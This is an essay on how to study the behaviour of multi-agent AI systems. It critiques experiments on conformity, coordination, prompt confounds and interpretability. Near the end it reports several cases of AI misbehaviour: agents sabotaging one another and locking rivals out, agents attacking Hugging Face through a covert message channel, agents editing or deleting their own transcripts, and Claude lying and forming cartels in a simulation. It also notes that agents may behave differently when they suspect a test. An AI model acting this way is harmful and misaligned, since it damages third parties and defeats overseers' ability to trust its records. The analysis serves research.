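The match at low values shows that concept training need not reduce reward. The agents may still play differently, as the two hill-climbing teams with similar rewards did earlier. Similarly, in the thesis's chase game, every team usually caught the evader when the pursuers were faster. But in 100 successful chases per team, greedy pursuers made the capture from any direction, while pursuers that could not see one another each made it from the same angle every time. These habits affected success only at lower speeds, where the greedy team began to fail first.

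A better comparison would measure the emergent behaviour itself, such as how many pairs of cooks divide the labour. This takes many training runs. If five of ten ordinary pairs and eight of ten concept pairs divided the labour, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 35% of the time.

Concept training could also create the dependence a researcher later finds. It makes every agent estimate its teammate's orientation, which an ordinary agent might never do. Cooks trained without the orientation concept came to rely on whether their teammate held soup, so the researcher's list of concepts affects which ones a team uses.

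Another risk is leakage, where an estimate carries information besides the concept it names. For example, an agent might report its teammate's position as 3.2 when the soup is ready and 3.0 when it isn't. Overwriting the position would also erase the information about whether the soup is ready, and the researcher would attribute the effect to the wrong concept.

To test for leakage, Grupen replaced all the estimates with true values during games of Clean Up. This removed any hidden signal, and the reward fell only slightly. Even that small drop may not be due to leakage, because the agents had learned to act on their own imperfect estimates.

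The main findings about teammates came from the cooking game, where Grupen used a different check. In the basic kitchen, new agents were trained without letting the reward shape their concept estimates, so they could not learn a hidden code that increased their reward. They received about as much reward as the usual concept agents. Leakage therefore seems a smaller concern than the possibility that the concept agents divide the work differently from ordinary ones.

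### Forcing agents into unfamiliar states

Overwriting an agent's estimate may give it a value it has never encountered, so a drop in reward may come from the unfamiliar value rather than from the loss of information.

Grupen examined this possibility for the pair of cooks that depended on orientation. The waiter's network scores each compass direction by how likely the tomato carrier is to face it. Grupen averaged these scores over moments when the carrier faced its most common direction to get an estimate with a realistic degree of confidence. Shifting the scores produced a matching estimate for each other direction.

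The reward fell even for directions that the waiter had often met, so unfamiliar directions cannot be the only cause of the damage. The result also suggests that the waiter needed to follow changes in the carrier's orientation, because the team did badly even though a permanent "south" is correct whenever the carrier faces south.

The test does not show whether unfamiliar combinations caused some of the loss. The waiter may often have encountered "facing south" and "beside the pot with a tomato" separately but seldom together, because the carrier turns east to use the pot. A researcher could avoid such combinations by taking the orientation from another moment when the other concepts had nearly the same values.

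Even after a realistic change, a few wrong moves may put the cooks in positions they never reached in training, and their later mistakes may result from those unfamiliar positions. Testing only the waiter's next action would avoid this.

### A choice between two letters

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia left the language models unchanged and simplified the setting in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). The agents start evenly split between two opinions, named k and z. The program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents' opinions under random names, and asks which opinion it wants to support. This repeats until all the agents agree or each has chosen ten times on average.

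The researchers describe the state of the group by its average opinion, m. If N₊ agents hold the first opinion and N₋ hold the second, then

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N

For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The same formula describes how atoms line up in a simple model of a magnet. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. In a group of 50 split 30 to 20, m is 0.2, and an agent joins the larger side 60% of the time if its β is 1 and 77% of the time if its β is 3.

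No lasting majority forms if β is below 1. Above that, one opinion wins but some agents keep switching away from it. When β is fairly large, the share of dissenters at any moment is about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about Ne^(−2β) of them. Complete agreement comes quickly once this number drops below about one, which happens when

β > ½ ln N

With a β of 2, about 2% of agents dissent. A group of 50 then has one dissenter and will soon agree completely, but a group of 1,000 has about 20 and will almost never do so.

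For most models β also fell as the group grew. The largest group that could readily agree was therefore limited:

| Model | Estimated size limit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

The figure for GPT-4 Turbo is weakly supported at the top of the range because the researchers timed a group of 1,000 only once. All four models are also old. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, found that majority-following did not decline with group size in the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, and so found no limit for them.

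The definition of agreement matters as much as the model. Here, a group of 1,000 with 20 dissenters counts as failing to agree, although 98% of its members do. If the concern is that trading agents will all sell at once, 98% of them selling would be almost as worrying.

AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly socialise without rigid rules. The comparison is loose, because Dunbar's number concerns relationships and these agents had none.

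### How much depends on the simplifications

Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the researchers deliberately left out a correct answer, memory, reward, unequal information and practical consequences. Leaving these out makes majority-following easy to isolate, but it also makes the size limits hard to apply elsewhere, because even small changes to the set-up can alter the result.

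The names of the options are one such detail. De Marzo and colleagues used letters because the models strongly preferred "yes" to "no". Swapping the names at random cancelled the weak preference between k and z but not the strong one for "yes", so the formula no longer fitted when the options were "yes" and "no". Most choices outside a laboratory are between options that mean something. The wording of the prompt also mattered, at least for Llama 3 70B, which responded very differently to two of the five versions.

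How agents learn what the others have chosen can also affect the result. De Marzo and colleagues asked the models to name the more frequent letter in a long list. When the two letters were nearly balanced, GPT-4o answered correctly 82.5% of the time with 51 letters and 76% with 501. The researchers concluded that the decline in β came from the social nature of the task, not from poor counting. Itkin gave GPT-4o the totals for each opinion along with the list. The model then followed the majority strongly at every size and the limit disappeared, which Itkin takes as evidence that the difficulty lay in reading the list.

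The two results are compatible. Itkin also found that GPT-4o could identify the more common opinion at any group size when asked only that. The model can find the majority on request and will follow it when given the totals, but it doesn't reliably work out the totals when asked to choose an opinion to support. A limit of 80 agents might not exist on a platform that displays vote counts.

Later experiments put some of the missing features back. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes two by De Marzo's team. In one, models compared the lengths of lines and did other simple visual tasks. They were always right when they answered alone, but often gave a wrong answer after reading that a group had chosen it. They conformed more when the prompt described the group as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

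The other experiment used 100 pairs of opinions on topics such as environmental policy. Each agent's choice depended on its own leaning as well as the majority's. Groups of 50 could still settle for a long time on a position that their members would not have favoured alone. Agents still followed the majority when the options were meaningful again, but β was no longer enough to predict the outcome.

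Group size may matter less when agents already have an answer of their own. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models readily adopted a group's answer when it was close to their own, but hardly ever when it was far from it. Raising the number of other participants from five to ten often made no significant difference, and in many cases the models chose the group's answer more often with five than with ten.

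De Marzo told Dolan that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier. That is plausible when the rewards favour agreement, as in the naming game. Coordination might be harder for agents with competing goals.

### Prompts that change more than one thing

A treatment can alter things that the prompt never mentions. Gui and Toubia studied this problem in simulated shoppers in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), using a real experiment with 40 products as a benchmark. When a researcher changes the price in a prompt, the model may also change its assumptions about the shop, the customer or the quality of the product, which can make the simulated response to price implausible.

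Suppose a model plays a customer who buys a drink at these rates:

| Assumed setting | Buys at $2 | Buys at $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive café | 90% | 70% |
| Ordinary shop | 50% | 30% |

The higher price reduces purchases by 20 percentage points in both settings. But the prompt doesn't mention the setting, and the model assumes an expensive café in 20% of the $2 prompts and 80% of the $4 prompts. Its purchase rates are

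$2: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%

$4: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

The higher price appears to increase sales. The researcher chose the price, but setting a number in a prompt does not by itself hold everything else fixed. The assumed setting is still a confounder, like demand in the example of the two pricing agents.

Gui and Toubia warn that the obvious remedy, stating the setting in every prompt, makes the stated details unnaturally prominent, so the simulated customer gives them more weight than a real one would. They recommend telling the model how the experiment is designed. For example, a prompt could explain that the researcher drew the price at random, so the price is not evidence about the shop.

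That advice suits models standing in for people, but it needs care when the AI agents are themselves the subject. If a purchasing agent in ordinary use would also take a high price as a sign of quality, that inference is part of its behaviour, and removing it would reduce fidelity. The researcher has to decide whether the question concerns the price alone or everything an agent would infer from it. The same decision arises when a prompt changes the number of sellers in a market, since "two sellers" may suggest a village to the agent and "twenty" a commodity exchange.

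Revealing the design also tells an agent that it is in an experiment, though agents may guess this without being told. Most of the 14 models that Barrie and Törnberg questioned identified the naming game as a coordination game from its description. Because the models were asked, this does not show that agents notice a test unprompted and act differently because of it.

If agents act differently when they suspect a test, their suspicion can distort comparisons between prompts as well as averages. Suppose agents fix prices in 40% of runs when they don't suspect a test and in 10% when they do. They suspect a test in 30% of runs with an ordinary prompt, and in 70% when the prompt includes a warning about competition law. Price-fixing then falls from 31% to 19% of runs with the warning, but only because more agents suspect a test. To detect this, a researcher could add an equally artificial sentence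 on an unrelated subject to the comparison prompt.

### Thirteen agents on the live Moltbook

Researchers can avoid an artificial setting by placing agents they control on a platform already in use. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, released in May 2026, Wilson, Dang and colleagues placed 13 agents on Moltbook for one week. Each agent ran about 400 sessions among more than 200,000 agents that the researchers did not control.

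One agent kept the default settings and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others differed from it in their personality file, four in their language model, and four in their operating rules. The rules combined high or low autonomy with full memory or none.

| Agent | Difference from the control | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities used |
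|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | Personality: speaks rarely | 9 | 0 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Explainer | Personality: explains at length | 261 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Contrarian | Personality: argues | 122 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Mirror | Personality: agreeable | 84 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Opus | Claude Opus 4.7 | 216 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 191 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1 |
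| GPT | GPT-5.4 | 96 | 0 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Maverick | High autonomy, full memory | 89 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Drifter | High autonomy, no memory | 66 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Low autonomy, full memory | 85 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Ghost | Low autonomy, no memory | 93 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 11 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that personality has the strongest effect, mainly because the Explainer wrote 28 times as much as the Oracle. The experiment shows that personality files still shape what agents write on a noisy live site. The ranking of the three factors is less certain, because it depends on how extreme the researchers made each personality. The Contrarian and the Mirror differ by only 38 words, while the four language models differ by up to 120.

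The largest weakness is that each configuration had only one agent, so the design can't show how much two agents with identical files would differ. The 400 sessions don't solve this, because they share one agent's history. Running five agents per configuration would have given a first estimate.

The agents also received different instructions at the start of each session. The control and the personality agents were told to engage according to their personality, the four agents with other models were told only to engage with the platform, and the four with other operating rules were told to follow their rules. All four agents with other models used more disagreement phrases than the control, and all four with other rules used fewer. The session instructions could account for part of either difference, and adding a control agent for each instruction would show how much.

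Wilson and colleagues suggest that agents without memory explore more widely because they form no attachment to a community. The Ghost, which had no memory, fits this suggestion, since it used 11 communities and the Sentinel used four. But the Drifter, which also had no memory, used only five, fewer than the Maverick's eight. With one agent in each cell, chance could have produced both differences. The number of communities also depends on how many posts were visible, and Moltbook hides a post if its author fails a maths puzzle.

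The live setting also didn't make the agents typical. In each session, usually 20 minutes apart, they followed a custom checklist that had them read the newest 25 posts and pick out three. The study measured 13 individuals, so it can't show how Moltbook as a whole would change if thousands of agents adopted the Contrarian's personality. Testing that would require control over far more of the site.

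### Experiments on a stand-in

On a common philosophical account, an experiment requires deliberate interference with the system under study. Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment*, points out that simulations don't meet this condition, because the researcher interferes only with a proxy. The intervention can show what causes what inside the proxy, but applying the result to the target system requires a further argument that the two are alike in the respects that matter.

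Mikhalevich cites a distinction by the philosophers Adrian Currie and Arnon Levy between a specimen, which is a representative sample of the target itself, and a proxy, which stands in for the target. A copy of a deployed language model with the same tools, instructions and memory is close to a specimen, while an agent retrained around a concept bottleneck is a proxy. But a group of specimens can still be a proxy for another group. For example, fifty exact copies of a firm's purchasing agent, set to choose between k and z, are a proxy for the market where that agent works.

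Researchers often defend a stand-in by showing that it reproduces a known pattern, but this is weak support if almost any system would reproduce that pattern. Itkin rebuilt EconAgent, a simulated economy whose households are language-model agents that decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Others had often cited its reproduction of Okun's law, which links unemployment to economic output, as a sign of realism. Itkin found that the same relation appears even when the households follow a rule with no economic behaviour, because the simulation's accounting produces it. EconAgent's link between unemployment and inflation did depend on how the agents behaved, so it is a better test.

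Itkin went further and replaced each agent with a formula of a dozen fitted numbers, so that even a large society takes little computation to run. This works well when all the agents react to the same public figure, because individual differences average out and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. It can fail when the agents see different figures. Suppose agents work only if they see a wage above 10, and half of them see 12 while the others see 6. Half will work, but a formula given the average wage of 9 predicts that nobody will. Adding more agents doesn't reduce this error.

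### Which claims can tolerate a poor likeness

An experiment needs to resemble the real system least when it only aims to show that something can happen. De Marzo and colleagues showed that agents can reach agreement without a reward, a memory or an instruction to agree. The simple setting strengthens this conclusion because it shows that agreement doesn't require any of the missing features. But the setting also lacked obstacles such as private information and competing goals, so the result is less informative about whether agents can agree when those are present.

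Claims about mechanism can also hold beyond a much simplified experiment, provided the target system contains the parts on which the mechanism depends. For example, agents can follow a majority only if they can see it. Where deployed agents see one another's choices, the experiments give good reason to look for majority-following. Its strength would have to be measured again, because a line of totals in the prompt was enough to change it for GPT-4o.

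A claim about how often something happens needs much more. The rate in use depends on the rate in each kind of situation, s, and on how common that situation is:

rate in use = Σₛ P(behaviour | s) × P(s in use)

Suppose pricing agents collude in 80% of markets where they can see one another's prices and in 5% of markets where they can't. A laboratory that tests only markets with visible prices reports 80%. If those make up a tenth of the markets in use, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 12.5%. More laboratory runs would make the 80% estimate more precise but no closer to 12.5%.

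Claims that something doesn't happen are just as vulnerable when the setting is simplified. If no group colludes in 100 independent runs, the researcher can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3% in that setting. That limit doesn't apply to settings the researcher didn't test, and a simplification may have removed the condition that triggers the behaviour. In Emergence World, for example, the Claude agents committed crimes only in the town they shared with other models.

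## How can observation and experiment be joined in one study?

Researchers can look for a possible cause in existing records, change that cause in new runs, and then check a prediction against fresh records from the baseline system. None of the studies below completes all three steps. Problems usually begin at the second step, when researchers change several things at once, or change one thing and attribute the result to another that they only measured. Researchers usually skip the third step.

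### From Diplomacy transcripts to hypotheses

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray them. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies two training runs in which the language model Qwen3-235B was trained to play it. The model improved in one run but not in the other. The two runs produced 6,400 game records of about 50,000 tokens each, too many to read.

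To find out what had changed during training, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, x, in which many ideas overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a much longer one, z, in which nearly every entry is zero:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

The network learns W and b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then rebuilds x from z. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and non-zero entries in z, so few entries are active at once. As a result, each entry, called a feature, often matches something people can name, such as references to Napoleon.

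This autoencoder had 262,000 features and belonged to a different model, Google's Gemma 3, which processed the transcripts after the games. The features therefore describe what the agents wrote, not the network activity that produced it, and editing a feature would not change how an agent played.

The search for hypotheses had three steps:

1. In 900 games from the successful run, the program recorded which features were active in the agent's own output.
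2. It calculated how strongly each feature's activity rose or fell over the course of training.
3. A language model described the most promising features, discarded the dull ones and grouped the rest. Each group became a hypothesis, such as "agents increasingly issue ultimatums".

Separately, language models summarised the games and proposed 14 hypotheses from the summaries.

Three experts rated some of the hypotheses. Yan and colleagues then gave AI judges two short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. They counted a hypothesis as validated if knowing it significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

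| Source of hypotheses | Expert ratings of "helpful" | Validated by AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Single features | 63% | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Grouped features | 85% | 26 of 29 (90%) |

The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but those hypotheses helped the judges least. The passages were only 250 tokens long, which probably disadvantaged hypotheses about long-term strategy.

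The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the researchers chose the passages. They picked one because it showed the behaviour and the other at random. A judge who hears that ultimatums increase with training will choose the passage with an ultimatum, and will be right even if ultimatums were equally common throughout training. The test therefore shows mainly that judges can recognise the behaviour. When the researchers drew both passages at random, hypotheses from features still helped, but by only 7 percentage points on average.

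People found the hypotheses harder to use. In a similar test with 32 volunteers, 8 of 18 hypotheses improved accuracy and the other 10 reduced it. The most useful, about dividing the map into "my area" and "your area", raised accuracy by 52 points. The least useful, about agents struggling less with the game's tools, lowered it by 48. The study collected only 277 responses, so the figures for individual hypotheses are rough.

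### Ten behaviours in one prompt

Yan and colleagues ran only one test of the hypotheses in which they changed an agent. They had the untrained model play France and added ten behaviours to its prompt, with three example messages for each. Its average score was 43.65, compared with 38.20 for the same model with the standard prompt, an improvement of 14.2%.

The statistical evidence is less clear than the reported p-value of 0.006. The paper describes ten games in each condition, with standard deviations of 8.06 and 2.24. Those figures give

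t = (43.65 − 38.20) / √(8.06²/10 + 2.24²/10) = 2.06

and a p-value slightly above 0.05. The reported t of 2.91 would be correct for 20 games in each condition. Either the researchers ran twice as many games as they describe, or the result is borderline.

Even a clear improvement would not show which behaviour helped. The agent might have benefited from one of the ten behaviours, from the sample messages, or from any long prompt about strategy. A comparison prompt of the same length, describing behaviours that did not change during training, would test the last possibility. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the behaviours one at a time and that causal relationships remain "largely untested".

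The experiment also can't show why the trained agent improved. A behaviour can help an untrained agent that reads about it even if that behaviour didn't contribute to the trained agent's gains. To test its contribution, the researchers would have to suppress it in the trained agent and see whether the score fell.

Two other findings would be easier to turn into causal claims. In the successful run, the agent learned to send duplicate messages, which earned it 0.02 points each. It also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues suggest that the rewarded habit spread to a similar action, but training could instead have made the agent more repetitive in general. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers could train several new agents without the message reward. If the habit did spread from messages to the diary, the duplicate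 diary entries should disappear along with the duplicate messages.

The other finding is that a single feature separated the two runs from step 6, though their rewards were similar until step 9. The feature tracked correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game, which only the agent in the successful run had learned. This could be a useful early warning, but with only one run of each kind, almost any difference between them would appear to predict success. To test it, the researchers could record the feature at step 6 in new runs, predict which runs will improve, and wait to see whether they do. They could also take a set of agents that haven't learned to use the tool and teach it to half of them.

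### A program that proposes causes and tests them

Testing each hypothesis by hand is slow, and *CAMO* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the work for simulations with language-model agents. The program searches for a small set of causes of one group outcome, such as how polarised a simulated society becomes, and treats each complete run as one observation.

Five language-model agents, separate from those in the simulation, divide the work:

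1. The first reads background material on the subject and lists possible causes, keeping contradictory ideas as alternatives.
2. The second merges these lists, works out how to calculate each factor from the records, and chooses one set of hypotheses to try.
3. The third selects the factors that help to predict the outcome and draws a graph of likely causes. Records often leave the direction of an arrow undecided.
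4. The fourth writes an experiment for each important undecided arrow. It specifies two runs that start from the same state with the same random seeds and differ only in the value of one factor.
5. The fifth runs the experiments. It confirms an arrow if the effect is consistent across several set-ups, and sends the program back to step 2 if the results contradict the hypotheses.

In step 3, the program adds a factor Z to its current set V if Z reduces the remaining uncertainty about the outcome Y by more than a threshold τ:

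H(Y | V) − H(Y | V, Z) > τ

The program then removes any factor that has become redundant, aiming to leave only the Markov boundary, the smallest set of factors that makes all the others useless for predicting Y. Finally, it traces the causes of those factors back to the agents' basic behaviour and the simulation's settings.

Yu and colleagues first tested CAMO on a simulated food-delivery platform with a known set of causes built in. The table compares the graphs that several methods recovered. Precision is the share of reported links that were real, recall is the share of real links that a method found, and F1 combines the two.

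| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Errors in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC, a standard algorithm that uses only records | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 23 |
| LLM-KBCI, which combines records with a language model's knowledge | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3 |
| CAMO with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1 |
| CAMO with Gemma3-27B | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 6 |

CAMO did best with a strong language model, but with Gemma3-27B it fell behind LLM-KBCI, which used DeepSeek-V3.2.

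Yu and colleagues tested what each part contributed by removing the parts one at a time from a version that used GPT-5 mini. The complete program made 5 errors in the full graph. It made 10 without the experiments and 23 without the first two agents, which supply hypotheses from background reading, so prior knowledge contributed more than the experiments did.

Food delivery is a familiar subject, so a language model's training data may already show that a shortage of drivers slows deliveries. The data may offer no such guidance about a new kind of agent society. Yu and colleagues could test whether CAMO depends on this prior knowledge by building a simulation in which some familiar relationships are reversed. If CAMO recovered the reversed links, it would be learning from the runs and not just repeating its training data.

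CAMO was also tested on two existing simulations with no known answer. One was Smallville, a simulated town where agents organised a Valentine's Day party. The other was AgentSociety, where the outcomes were polarisation and the spread of inflammatory messages. CAMO ranked possible interventions by how likely they were to change the outcome. For each of the three outcomes, three of its top five interventions were effective on average. The best competing methods had two for the party, two or three for polarisation and about one for inflammatory messages.

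These results depend on several assumptions. Each experiment must change only its target, which is hard to guarantee when the change is a new line in a prompt. The simulated shoppers, for example, inferred from a high price that the café was expensive. The paired runs must also share everything else, including every source of randomness, and the records must contain the important common causes or the data to calculate them. Yu and colleagues accept that the program may miss a confounder that nobody logged.

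A causal arrow confirmed by experiment can still be indirect. If changing the number of drivers changes customer satisfaction, the experiment shows a causal effect, but that effect may pass entirely through delivery times. Yu and colleagues also limit their claims to the simulator, where every experiment takes place.

### Three prompts and a measure of coordination

In *CAMO*, a program could calculate the outcome directly. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, began with something less tangible, namely whether a group works as a unit or is just a collection of individuals.

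Groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents played a guessing game. In each round, every agent picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many others there were. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents that all think alike do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. If the target is 95, ten guesses of 9 give 90 and ten guesses of 10 give 100, so identical agents swing between the two totals. The group succeeds if, for example, five agents settle on 9 and five on 10.

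Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended repeatedly guessing the middle of the remaining range. A second prompt also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin. The third added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess.

The main measure was synergy, the information that two agents provide together but neither provides alone. Suppose you want to know whether two coin tosses will match. Seeing one coin tells you nothing, but seeing both tells you the answer, so all the information is synergy. Riedl divided the information that two agents' current guesses give about their next guesses, T, into four parts:

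I(X₁, X₂; T) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundancy + synergy

Redundancy is information that either agent could provide without the other.

Such measures can show structure even in random data, especially in short records. Riedl therefore compared each group with shuffled versions of its own record. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which removed any stable roles. Another rearranged short blocks of rounds, which broke up longer patterns of mutual adjustment. Riedl also subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that searched for the number while ignoring the others.

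| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona, plus thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Current guesses of three agents predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |
| Stable differences between agents | Fewest groups | More | Most |
| Success in the game | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

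The second and third rows are good evidence that the wording of a prompt can change how a group coordinates, because each of the 600 groups ran separately. The evidence on synergy is less stable. In the main test, synergy was least common under the third prompt. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two, one way of removing trends left no sign of synergy under that prompt (p = 0.991), but subtracting the simulated agents left signs of it under that prompt alone (p = 0.025). A second measure, based on the error of the whole group, was significant in only 3.5% of individual groups, fewer than the 5% or so expected by chance, so the evidence from that measure depends on tests that pool all the groups.

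The third prompt also told agents to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", so some of the differences between agents were part of their instructions. This makes those differences a weaker example of emergence. Riedl didn't test this instruction without personas, so its effect without them is unclear.

### Changing a prompt is not changing synergy

Riedl argues that the right kind of coordination improves performance. In a regression, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents Riedl's study as a model of how to test for emergence, and repeats the finding that performance improves only when both are present.

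But Riedl set the prompts and only measured the synergy, so groups with more synergy may have differed in other ways that helped them win. For example, an easy target might affect both synergy and success, which is why Riedl adjusted for difficulty. Successful groups also stop playing sooner and leave shorter records, so Riedl measured synergy over the first ten rounds and adjusted for the 23% of groups that had finished by then. These corrections are sensible, but they can't remove the effects of unmeasured differences.

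A further analysis estimated that 3.4 percentage points of the third prompt's effect on success passed through synergy (95% interval from about zero to 7, p = 0.053). This estimate assumes that synergy and success have no unmeasured common cause, which assigning prompts at random does not guarantee.

Results from other models also raise doubts. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success was 60% under the plain prompt, 75% with personas, and 71% when agents with personas were also told to think about others. With Qwen3, the figures were 51%, 71% and 58%. Personas seem to have helped these models, but adding the instruction meant to improve coordination did not raise success further.

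A better test would disrupt the coordination without changing the prompts. Riedl could run pairs of groups with the same target and swap half their agents after ten rounds. Each agent would keep its prompt and memory but lose some of the partners it had adapted to. If coordination matters, these groups should do worse than groups that stay together.

### A conflict recreated in the laboratory

Anthropic says that behaviour it had observed in deployment inspired its experiment on conflicting goals, although it gives no details of the original case.

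Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model the job of rewriting the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the software ran on a fourth. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated this 120 times for each model.

With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. Anthropic sorted the endings into four classes:

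- **Force:** an agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to stop.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or were never settled. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent using Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its language, and the losers accepted the result.

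These four classes describe how a conflict ended, not how much damage it did. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and later reversed its actions, and Anthropic counted the episode as a truce. A 98% truce rate therefore doesn't mean that the agents avoided force in 98% of episodes. Recording whether any agent used force at any point would measure the risk better.

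The experiment shows that these agents can end up in serious conflict without an instruction to compete or any hostile outsider. Incompatible tasks are therefore a plausible explanation of the original sighting, but not an established one, because Anthropic reports no comparison in which the agents had compatible tasks. Agents that find unexplained changes to their work might suspect sabotage even if they all want the same result. It may also matter that the agents had enough access to lock one another out and that nobody had told them about one another.

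The experiment also does not show how often such conflicts occur in deployment, because Anthropic chose a situation in which a clash was almost certain. In ordinary use, two agents may rarely receive incompatible jobs, or a person may step in long before four hours have passed.

### What an investigation after the event can't settle

Sometimes the original event is so serious that investigators reconstruct it in detail. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer security tasks, some of which were impossible. It meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software service, and many went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face.

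Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* gives a valuable account of who communicated with whom, based on what OpenAI and the research organisation METR worked out from the records. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active. Nine of the 30 agents whose records were sampled had received work that could be traced to it, though with so small a sample the true share could be between about 15% and 49%.

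Parts of the records may be unreliable. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, the independent review found that agents had worked out how to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts. Investigators can compare transcripts with network logs or other agents' copies of a message, but there may be no other copy of deleted reasoning.

Even complete records would not settle how much the message board caused agents to take risks. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* reports the finding that the board made some agents more likely to do so, and some agents did cite their peers' actions as a reason to continue. But Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking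 for ways to cheat. The strength of its influence is therefore unclear.

An invented example shows how misleading it could be to compare agents that read the board with those that didn't. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 agents are already looking for ways to cheat, and that 90% of them find the board, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose also that 60% of the would-be cheats and 5% of the others break the rules whether or not they read the board, so reading it has no effect. The rate of rule-breaking in the records will still be 52% among readers and only 9% among non-readers.

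In early July, OpenAI took the shared service offline and rebuilt it, which cleared the board of messages for a few days. The interruption is of little use as a natural experiment because agents had also been using the service to reach the internet. If rule-breaking fell during those days, the cause could have been the loss of the messages or of the internet connection.

Anderson lists other uncertainties, including how much safety training the agents had received. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse. Any of these conditions might have been necessary for the attack, and a single incident isn't enough to determine which.

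OpenAI could learn more by repeating the tests in sealed copies of the environment. Each group of agents would either have a message board or not, and its tasks would be either solvable or impossible. Running each of the four combinations in several separate copies would show whether the board increases rule-breaking, and whether it does so only when agents are stuck. Another condition could give agents a board containing only harmless messages, to separate the effect of what their peers write from the effect of having a channel.

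Researchers can test a suspected cause by changing it, even when it lies in training. Anderson reports that Claude lied and formed cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it trained Opus 4.8 without either. This is stronger evidence than a plausible account of the transcripts, but removing both kinds of training together doesn't show which was responsible.

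### A procedure, applied to the conflict between coding agents

The conflict between coding agents is a good case for a complete study, because the behaviour appeared in deployment and Anthropic can already reproduce something like it.

1. **Define the pattern.** The researchers write down what counts as a conflict before reading more records. One definition might be that an agent undoes or blocks another agent's work at least twice without asking a person. Two people apply it to the same transcripts, including some in which agents shared a project peacefully, and the researchers revise it until the two agree on most cases.

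2. **Reproduce it unaltered.** They rebuild some of the original situations in a sealed environment with the same models, instructions, tools and permissions, and run each one many times. If no conflict appears, the copy probably lacks something important, and the researchers should look for it before going further.

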